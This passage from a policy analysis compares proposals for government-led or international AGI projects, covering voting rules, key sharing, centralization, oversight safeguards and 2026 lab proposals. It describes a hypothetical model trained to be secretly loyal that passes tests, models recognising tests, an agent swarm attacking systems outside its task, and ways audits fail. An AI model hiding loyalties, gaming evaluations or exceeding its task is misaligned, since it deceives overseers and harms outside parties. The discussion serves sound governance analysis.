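The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be set aside for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which lab to hire, limits on the principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and which outside countries are in good standing.

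Forethought's main design also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition. To see how much this matters, suppose the members vote on whether to deploy a new model. Assume that governments have bought all the shares for sale, that countries in good standing can vote their 10 per cent (which the plan leaves unclear), and that the eight smaller founders each hold 1.875 per cent.

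| Who votes to deploy | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Main design | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and every non-founder | 85% | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block any decision in either version. Under the main design, any four of the eight other founders can also block a deployment, though together they have only 7.5 per cent of the votes. Under the draft treaty, blocking a deployment takes more than a third of the votes, so the eight, who together have 15 per cent, can't do it without other members' votes.

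Unsold shares also affect who can pass a major decision. On the first day, before anyone has bought the 23 per cent, the founders hold the only votes if countries in good standing do not vote. The United States has 52 of these 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could pass any major decision alone under the draft treaty. If countries in good standing did vote, and companies later bought the whole 23 per cent, which carries no votes in their hands, the American share would be 52 of 77, still just over two-thirds. The drafters could instead require two-thirds of all shares, including unsold ones. All nine founders would then have to agree on any major decision on the first day, so New Zealand alone could block it. Diplomats would surely notice this, but it shows how much the balance of power depends on a rule that nobody has written yet.

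Starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions. The draft treaty does require a "responsible scaling policy", approved by two-thirds of the votes. Such policies usually tie more capable models to stronger safeguards. The allies would have a say in the pace if the policy made each new run conditional on evidence of safety that they could examine. Under a vague policy, the United States could set the pace with its 52 per cent of the votes.

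### Protection against an American takeover

Votes are of little use if the host country can seize the computers. The plan puts half of the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut them down. If any leader could use the switches alone, that leader would have much more power than the vote provides. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might well refuse, and suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

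The founders would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the consent of six governments. One suitable method is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple case with three countries, any two of which must cooperate, the decryption key is a number on the vertical axis of a graph. An engineer draws a random sloping line through it and gives each country a different point on the line, away from the axis. Countless lines pass through one point, so a country learns nothing from its own, but two points fix the line and show where it crosses the axis. For six countries out of nine, the engineer replaces the line with the curve

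*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *k* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine *k*, and five reveal nothing about it.

Distributed keys protect a model's weights in storage. But running the model normally requires decrypting them inside a data centre, and a government that controlled the building might be able to copy them at that point. The keys would make a seizure slower and more obvious, but may not prevent it.

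Bostrom would rely on investors instead. He argues that if rich and powerful Americans owned shares in the project, they would have personal reasons to resist a seizure, which an agreement between governments would not give them. Forethought's plan could have some of this effect, since companies can buy in.

### The case for a limited say

Forethought argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. This arrangement makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. It has some precedent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted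 voting. It also warns that weighted voting exposes weaker members to exploitation and that states comply less well with decisions made this way.

The second argument is that the first AGI project might become the world's government without anyone having planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that alignment works. Someone must then decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI can improve itself into superintelligence before anyone else catches up, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent them from building superintelligence. The board would also decide whether to give power back.

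This requires AI progress to be very fast, to last a long time, and to depend little on chips or other help from outside the project. Forethought doesn't know whether these conditions will hold, but thinks nobody can rule them out. If they do, the project's voting rules are a kind of world constitution, and the worst outcome is that one person takes control of the project. Several governments can resist an autocrat better than one can. Forethought would therefore make the arrangement temporary. It would also fix each country's votes in advance, so that no country could gain power by creating a huge population of digital citizens.

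It also defends the small membership by arguing that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight powers of ten, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only about one. This is a reasonable way to compare dictatorship with everything else, but it is much less persuasive to the more than seven billion people outside the founding countries, who would have little reason to measure their exclusion in powers of ten rather than numbers of people.

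The coalition plan would reduce the danger that a world government became a dictatorship, but it may also make a world government more likely. Other countries could threaten a purely American project, for instance by withholding the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition including those countries would have fewer opponents able to stop it.

### Banning only the most dangerous abilities

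The exception for outside labs comes from another note in the series, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. On this view, the ability to do AI research is the most worrying because it could set off the kind of runaway progress that Aschenbrenner predicted. The project would therefore have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at producing something like an engineered pathogen. Other companies could still build powerful AI for other purposes.

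A government could require companies to get permission before each large training run, the stricter option and the one in the draft treaty. Or it could let them train freely and punish anyone whose model turned out to have the forbidden ability. Only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so under either option inspectors could test the models during training or even work inside the labs. Forethought compares the rule to financial fraud law, which works even though no statute lists every kind of fraud.

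Governments would also pay for AI abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could award prizes or promise to buy a system that reached a given standard. A rival country with good forecasting software might be safer for everyone, and companies that could still sell advanced products would have less reason to fight the project.

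One reader replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. Software is the difficult case because machine-learning engineers spend much of their time writing and testing code, so a model that is excellent at general programming will probably be good at their work too. Inspectors who forbade such models would ban one of the most valuable AI products, but allowing them could let outside labs get most of the way to the forbidden ability. Somebody could also add that ability later by training a permitted model further, a risk Forethought itself lists. The rule might work well for a system that screens patients for cancer, but the large general models companies most want to build are much harder to classify.

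### China, Washington and the author's doubts

The plan invites China to buy shares, but on poor terms. China would have to stop training its own frontier models unless the project permitted it. Even if it bought the entire 23 per cent and received its portion for good standing, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes, too few to block a major decision. Bostrom thinks China might close its labs more readily for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, but he calls a deal in which both countries give up their own efforts "quite remote" at present.

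If China refused, it would face an American-led coalition that was denying it chips and trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage in a similar situation. The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty is supposed to reduce this danger, but China would have to trust that promise when the coalition no longer had much to fear from breaking it.

American leaders, by contrast, may not need the bargain. Forethought suggests that they would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or start a rival project. Such threats would be credible only if governments expected an intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks it more likely that American leaders will expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing costs would be the main attraction, and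 it's not obvious why they would give allies a veto over deployment in return.

The timing of renegotiation is also worse for the partners than it was under Intelsat. Europe accepted American dominance in 1964 because it expected to be stronger when the terms came up for renewal. The AGI treaty would have to be replaced within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have far more power over its partners than it has now, and that prospect makes a promise to renegotiate much less valuable to them.

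Another difficulty is keeping the technology from spreading. One reader of the Intelsat history thought a multinational project could hardly do this, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Forethought replied that Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, while an AGI project could share only some of its own, and that member countries would have less reason to build or publish their own models.

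Forethought published the plan as work in progress, doesn't intend to develop it further, and describes its specifics as almost certainly wrong. According to the footnotes, the author has become more hesitant about the plan since writing it, because a software-only intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be mild, and because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. If progress is slower, the first project is less likely to end up ruling the world, and if companies have good reasons to solve alignment themselves, there is less need for a monopoly that can pause. The project would still concentrate power, which was the main worry in Forethought's earlier paper on a single Western project.

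### Winning the race or controlling the technology

Forethought wants the US to lead mainly so that it can slow down safely, which puts its aims closer to those of safety advocates. But its coalition would still fund larger training runs and continue to superintelligence, whereas Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades and would mean giving up useful AI in the meantime.

Under the draft treaty, the plan is closer to a race project with allied investors. The United States could start each new training run without its partners' consent. It might also be able to deploy the resulting system without their consent, at least until other governments had bought enough shares. The allies would share the costs and restrain their own companies, and China would have good reason to think it was in a race.

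The proposal would become a plan for controlling the technology if the treaty included the condition that six founders agree to major decisions, and counted the next large training run as one of those decisions. The United States would still lead the project and could veto anything, but it could no longer go faster than most of its allies thought safe. Race advocates would probably then reject the plan, because four governments with a few per cent of the votes could make the United States wait while China caught up.

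## What changes when several AGI projects become one

MAGIC, the American-led coalition and the secure facility that Aschenbrenner predicted would all leave fewer organizations training frontier models, which would have some consequences whatever the founders' motives. In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined what would happen if there were one Western AGI project instead of several. By "Western" they mostly meant American, since they expected no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. They considered competition among Western labs, competition with China, the theft of model weights and the concentration of power. They found the overall effect very unclear, but guessed that one project would probably be worse.

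### How a president might get to one project

A government can merge the existing projects or close all but the leading one. Congress could pass a law to do either. The president might achieve almost the same result without a new law by using the Defense Production Act to take nearly all the computing power suitable for frontier training, a route that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

Labs that rent their computers would suffer first, because cloud companies would have to serve the government before them. A lab with its own data centres could keep using its existing chips, unless the government ordered it to hand over that capacity too. Without new chips it would fall behind as training runs grew, though better algorithms would partly make up for this for a while.

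The experts who doubt that this would work have good reasons. Before using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't be met in any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI companies would very likely challenge such a finding. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back in less than two months. No statute authorised Truman's seizure, so a president who relied on the Act would have a stronger case. Congress could also decline to renew the Act, most of which expires unless lawmakers extend it every few years.

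### Competition among Western labs

Labs that fear one another have a reason to release models early and take fewer precautions. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, fewer teams means less danger as long as enmity stays the same. Hadshar and Davidson accept that one project would reduce this pressure but think the reduction might be small. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulators could restrain several labs without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Labs examine their rivals' systems for flaws, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

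Customers may not care enough for a race to the top to work. One critic who revisited the Forethought paper in 2025 noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against a race to the top, but he did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

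The same critic had a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if nobody hurried. Any project that builds an AGI could produce a misaligned one, so the risk grows with the number of projects. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of getting at least one is 5 per cent with one project and 26 per cent with six. The critic thinks one may be enough for a catastrophe, even in a world with several aligned systems, because destroying people is easier than protecting them. An attacker can use extortion or an engineered virus, and deaths can't be reversed.

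Davidson replied that one good project might save everyone. It could discover how to align AI and share the method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or demonstrate a way of building AI that is both safe and profitable. The critic thought that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully reducing the danger, but doubted that a company would share a solution to alignment with its competitors, because it would be so valuable.

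These two views imply very different odds for the same labs. Suppose each project has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, independently of the others. With one project, the world's chance is also 40 per cent. With five, it is 1 per cent if all must succeed (0.4⁵) and 92 per cent if one success is enough (1 − 0.6⁵). Real labs use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which brings both figures closer to 40 per cent.

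Davidson thinks that a single success matters more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. If he is right, several projects are safer at first and one is safer later. A government would then have to merge the labs when they were most powerful, which would be awkward.

### Speed at home and in China

A longer lead over China would allow the United States to slow down when its models became dangerous. Pooling the labs' computers might lengthen that lead, but Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons it might not. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might merge its own labs in response, possibly more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

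John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Forethought had missed the most important point, that centralization would massively slow AI progress. Hadshar and Davidson had counted bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink the American lead. But for someone like Wentworth, who wants more time to solve alignment, it may be the best thing about a single project.

Wentworth argued that the Manhattan Project, though centralized and very fast, is not a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it created an effort instead of merging several. Britain did have a programme, which later joined the American one. He offered fusion power as a better comparison. In the 1960s many groups were testing different designs. Then supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, persuaded governments to concentrate on building very large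 ones, and Wentworth believes this stopped most work on alternatives for about half a century.

Another reader thought fusion had needed better magnets and electronics to progress, and that governments had centralized the research because it was so hard. Somebody else pointed out that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which governments could have kept testing. Until one of those designs produces useful power, it's hard to know how much centralization set the field back.

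A simpler reason to expect a slowdown is that a single project may not be run as well as the best of the private labs would have been. When several labs compete, the pace of the frontier depends on the best-run lab. With only one project, it depends on how well one management makes thousands of decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. However, a monopoly could charge customers more and pay researchers less, which would leave it more money for computers.

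Slower American progress would give researchers more time only while China stayed behind or slowed down too. China's published models trail American ones by about three months, which leaves little room to slow down. The case for merging American labs to slow progress therefore depends heavily on an agreement with China, or on export controls that keep China from catching up.

A single project would be easier to stop than several. A president who wanted a pause would have fewer people to persuade, and researchers who saw signs of deception could investigate without worrying that another American lab would overtake them. A reader made this point to Hadshar, who agreed, though the reader added that a government which closely supervised several labs might also be able to stop them all.

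### Stealing the weights

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and would probably get the best protection the government can provide. It would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would try harder to steal its model weights and start earlier, before the project had finished building its defences.

One of their readers used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the advantage of having only one target. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a centralized project. If it has to divide its effort among three labs, it might have only a 33 per cent chance at each. But it needs only one success, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Three labs would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each fell to about 21 per cent. But if centralization provoked an attack with a 70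 per cent chance of success, the advantage would disappear.

The number of employees also matters, since any of them could be a spy. Hadshar imagined a government merging three labs of 100 staff each and then expanding the project to 1,000 people to beat China. The merged project would have only one computer network to defend, but more than three times as many people to vet.

She also questioned whether the comparison should decide the matter, because if three labs are secure enough, it makes little difference that one would be more secure. She thought the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states. That seems possible, but she and Davidson say they are not security experts, and no one would know whether she was right until a government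 had protected several labs at that level.

China's reaction may depend on why the US centralizes. Davidson believes that China would react to Washington putting everything into AGI, even if American models were no better than before. One reader suggested that a government might centralize to make AI safe, which could look less threatening. Hadshar agreed that this motive would make a difference but thought it much less likely, given how much talk of beating China there already was.

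### Power in fewer hands

Most of the effects described so far could go either way. Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, although they don't know how much.

A merged project would have more resources than any one lab has now, and fewer outsiders would know enough to notice what it was doing wrong. Competing labs have to sell good models cheaply or lose customers to their rivals, but a monopoly could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. People outside the project would then have much weaker tools for earning a living, doing research or resisting its demands. The project would probably also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's time with other labs.

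Keeping several labs does not guarantee that power stays divided. If one company's AI automates AI research, that company might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson would respond with outside oversight. They would also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective compute (computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as its best. On the trends Aschenbrenner described, effective compute grows about ninefold a year, so competitors could buy models slightly more than a year behind the leader's. If AI were speeding up research, that gap would be shorter, but a few months might matter much more.

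A single project could operate under similar rules, but it would have no competitors to take its customers if it stopped serving them, and the officials who made the rules could change them. Hadshar and Davidson reached their tentative verdict mainly because they have seen no plan for a single project that they consider anywhere near strong enough to prevent abuse. They also doubt that the benefits would be large, since regulators could limit competition among American labs without a merger, China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up, and the government could protect more than one set of model weights.

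Much of this depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so on their view centralization could reduce that risk by at most ten percentage points. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for a much larger possible reduction. One reader noted that it matters who controls an AGI project only if people remain in control of the AGI.

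Forethought's later proposal for an international project reaches a different tentative conclusion. Its author thinks a coalition of democracies would be better than well-regulated private companies, because a near-monopoly on AGI could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. But the author's main reasons for doubt include concentration of power, bureaucracy and bad decisions.

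Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well a government manages them. Either a single project with strong checks or several under careful regulation could be much better than the other arrangement managed badly. They would therefore rather improve both arrangements than campaign for either. This is sensible advice for researchers but less helpful to a government, because a merger would be hard to undo if the checks turned out to be weak.

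### One project that only pre-trains

The discussion of the Forethought paper includes a more detailed version of the compromise that Hadshar and Davidson suggest. A single project would only pre-train and test models, and more than five private companies would do the rest. The companies would also check each product for the dangers of its particular use.

The rules would ban the project from any other business. It would have no retail customers to charge monopoly prices, and it could not spend its profits on lobbying or use its models to influence public opinion. Officials would monitor it closely. Western labs would no longer compete to do larger pre-training runs, so they would have less reason to rush the most dangerous stage, though the project could still be racing against China.

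The companies would still compete at post-training, which is increasingly important, so some of the haste would move there. A company might also add a dangerous ability during post-training, after the central project had tested the model. A regulator could test the final products too, but it would then have to supervise several labs, which the single project was partly meant to avoid.

Power would also remain concentrated inside the project. The project could do enough post-training to create AI agents for its own research, and it would have each model before anyone else. If its staff used the newest model to build a better one and released neither, outside companies would be selling products based on obsolete technology. A law could set a deadline for handing over each new model, but inspectors would need to know that the model existed. The design is better than a monopoly that does everything,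 mainly because it leaves several companies with strong models and skilled researchers who could raise the alarm.

### Safeguards that would slow a race

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safeguards for an AGI project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. The safeguards cover emergency reporting, pauses, a board, audits, research on verifying treaties, planning for international crises, and the use of AI to automate research.

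The board's checkpoints would probably cause the longest delay. Engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, before pre-training a model, post-training it, using it inside the project or giving it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable method for an AI model far more capable than existing ones. Such a model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and that its leaders should accept a delay in reaching AGI.

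The limit on automated research would matter later, when the race was likely to be closest. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. Accepting that limit would be a serious sacrifice for race advocates, who expect the first country with AGI to extend its lead by using AI to build better AI. A competitor with no such limit could catch up.

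A single project would lose less from an emergency stop than competing projects would. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. Staff might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from more senior people and finally from the board. The president could also order an immediate halt. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. A saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, but each false alarm would delay the project by little more than an hour.

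The burden of routine testing depends on how often it happens. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, that means six rounds of tests for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and two for Google DeepMind.

Her other measures would hardly slow the project. She wants a protected way for staff to disagree with their managers, and an urgent message system modelled on one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An audit team would check whether people followed the rules, and a separate group would estimate the risk at each stage. Research on verification could eventually make it easier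 to slow down, because the United States and China could then check that neither was training a forbidden model.

A single project can apply one set of pause rules without worrying that a less careful American lab will get ahead. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if such a competitor was overtaking it. But a national race project would still be competing with China, so its leaders would feel much the same temptation to lower safeguards.

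Most of these safeguards deal with AI that might misbehave and do much less to stop people from misusing AI that works. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge whether a model is technically safe, and deliberately gives it no say in what the government does with the model. A president could satisfy the board at every checkpoint, obtain a perfectly obedient system, and use it to stay in power. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the project to plan for an attempted coup by its own staff, but otherwise treats the concentration of power as outside her scope.

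### How a few people could abuse a single project

Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or warn others. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that advanced AI could do the work of most of these accomplices. In their hypothetical case, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and gradually turn it to their own ends. The danger therefore already exists in private labs, but in a government project, the people who control the AI could also have an army and a police force.

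In the invented country of Arden, Birch is now the only AGI project and works for the prime minister. Birch's director and ten engineers have a model that the public knows nothing about. They start by running copies of it that do not appear in the official records. The copies break into politicians' email, work out who could be threatened or bribed, and write the messages. The engineers then train the next model to be secretly loyal to the director. It behaves normally in tests, but its advice favours the director's interests, and in an emergency it obeys the director. Ministries adopt it to draft policy, and the army to control drones. By the time of a political crisis, the director may have more control over the state than the prime minister.

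The prime minister could abuse the project with much less secrecy. Officials often limit a leader by refusing to carry out an illegal order or by carrying it out slowly. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI could have it read the opposition's messages, find tax offences by hostile newspaper owners and select protesters for arrest. Each step could look like a measure to save money or protect the country.

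These abuses call for different checks:

| Abuse | Check that could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff secretly run copies of the model | Outside auditors compare computing use with approved work | Staff falsify the records |
| Staff train a secret loyalty into the model | Outside auditors examine the training data and test the model | The loyalty does not show in any test |
| One person takes the weights | Several people hold parts of the key | They all answer to the same boss, or the thief copies a model while it is running |
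| The head of government uses AI against opponents | Courts forbid it, and the legislature cuts off funds or removes the leader | Judges and legislators find out too late, or the leader ignores them |
| The project withholds its best models | The legislature requires it to share them | Nobody outside knows that they exist |
| The host country uses AI to dominate others | Foreign partners stop supplying chips or shut down data centres on their soil | The host no longer needs them |

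Judges and legislators are best at dealing with abuses that happen in public. Truman's seizure of the steel mills was front-page news, and the owners sued at once. In a secret project, the victims may not know about the abuse. Auditors, staff who can report wrongdoing safely, and a few legislators with security clearance would have to bring out the facts before the courts or the legislature could act.

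Oversight also depends on who can dismiss the overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for audits and a board whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval, much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, and in June he dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners. Such officials can restrain a project's managers, but they offer weak protection against a president. The same is true of five keyholders who all work for the executive branch. The keys would be a better check if the legislature, a court and a foreign government each held some.

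Foreign partners are harder for a leader to dismiss. They would have a strong interest in preventing an American project from dominating them, though perhaps less interest in protecting Americans from their own government. A partner that received a generous share of the benefits might prefer not to scrutinize the project. And if the first AGI project became a de facto world government, as Forethought fears it might, the partners would be part of the government that needed checking.

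Having only one project would also make auditing harder. To examine a model much more capable than they are, auditors would probably need help from another AI, and the only one good enough might be a copy of the same model, which would share any secret loyalty the original had. An independent lab with its own system could provide a second opinion. But when competition among labs is fierce, executives can use it as an excuse to skip checks. By the time of his 2025 exchange with the critic, Davidson had become more worried about racing, but he still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

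## Whether the two sides support the same thing

Race advocates and safety advocates seem to have arrived at one policy for opposite reasons. That impression depends on three premises:

1. Both sides want governments to lead the building of AGI.
2. They want the same project.
3. Their aims are opposed.

If the two sides want the same project but have incompatible aims, they agree on a means and could vote for the same bill, then fight over how to use the project. If they want different projects, they agree only on the term "government-led AGI project". If their aims are compatible, their agreement isn't puzzling, since people who share a goal often worry about different obstacles to it.

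### Who still wants a government-led project

In late 2024, it was easy to find supporters of government-led AGI projects on both sides. The congressional commission had just asked for a crash programme, Aschenbrenner had defended putting the national security state in charge, and the MAGIC proposal for an international laboratory was a year old. By late 2026, many people on each side want something else.

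President Trump wants America to dominate AI, but he has left the work to the companies. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the pact refers only vaguely to future laws. The vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Under the accord, the government doesn't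 set the aim or pace of the work and can't fine a company that breaks its promises.

Free-market advocates reject a government project on principle. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and that licences and review procedures would protect whichever firms the government had already approved. This should trouble race advocates, because a national project might commit the country to the wrong lab. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects even to the government owning part of the AI companies. In June he called a proposal to do so a "stupidity tax", according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Trump, however, hinted that he liked the idea.

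Safety advocates have moved away from a central laboratory too. The later plans by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues put a ban first, and others want an inspectorate with no laboratory. The most detailed recent alternative, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would increase the number of developers, which is the opposite of MAGIC's approach.

### Plan A and its dozens of companies

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one describes what they think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

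Larsen and his co-authors begin their plan by predicting that the winner of a secret race would have only a small lead and would not slow down alone. If the winner's AI escaped human control, everyone might die. If it stayed obedient, a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months, which might be long enough to take over the world.

Plan A deals with both dangers by making all AI research public. Governments could then see what every developer was doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world could also catch up with the leaders, so no small group would have sole command of the best systems. To discourage cheating, the two powers would agree to "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could wreck the other's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals will threaten each other's data centres anyway, whereas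 Plan A would make the threat part of a treaty.

Under Plan A, governments would control the pace, but private companies would do the work and decide what to build within the limits. The plan is therefore closer to international regulation than to a government-led project, and it is the opposite of centralization.

The plan depends heavily on the agreement lasting. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if every team's capability is public and enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 54 per cent with four teams. The same formula gives 90 per cent with 24. Having dozens of companies at the frontier would therefore be safe only while governments kept them from racing. Tom Davidson of Forethought has a related worry, which he calls "dry tinder". Countries would go on building data centres whose owners could not use them for the most dangerous research, and if the agreement broke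 down, they could quickly redirect the computing power to that research. Limiting the hardware would reduce the danger and be easier to enforce, but it would also mean giving up some useful AI in the meantime.

### The heads of the labs

Some people who run AI companies used to speak favourably of public projects. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every other developer agreed to one, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI*. He imagined the world's best scientists taking the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards.

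By July he was asking for something closer to those standards. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes Hassabis's plan for an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers pay for and which polices them under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if they became too dangerous. Hassabis may still want a CERN, but the standards body needs far less agreement between countries and lets Google keep its laboratory.

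Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar change. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes him saying in March that it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed instead that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

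Dario Amodei of Anthropic had started this discussion in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed first having evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

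His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into an outline for a law. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept the resident evaluators. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would still allow four to six generations of models a year, so it would limit the fastest kind of progress but would not halt development.

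Even this modest coordination needs government help, because Amodei acknowledges that companies can't lawfully make some of the agreements he wants without it. Four customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they broke competition law by agreeing to slow down, according to Lau and colleagues. So a safety advocate can want a good deal of government action without wanting the government to lead an AGI project.

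Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Rich companies can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that count against the accusation. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable for carelessness even when they have obeyed every regulation. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask Congress for protection from both.

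Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, dislikes the plan for nearly the opposite reason. He welcomes regulation but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic, which he points out is currently winning, would stay in front if everybody slowed down together. Amodei offers developers a way to slow down without losing their commercial advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a chilly reception outside his company. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the September essay, so the reception may have more to do with the details of a law than with slowing down.

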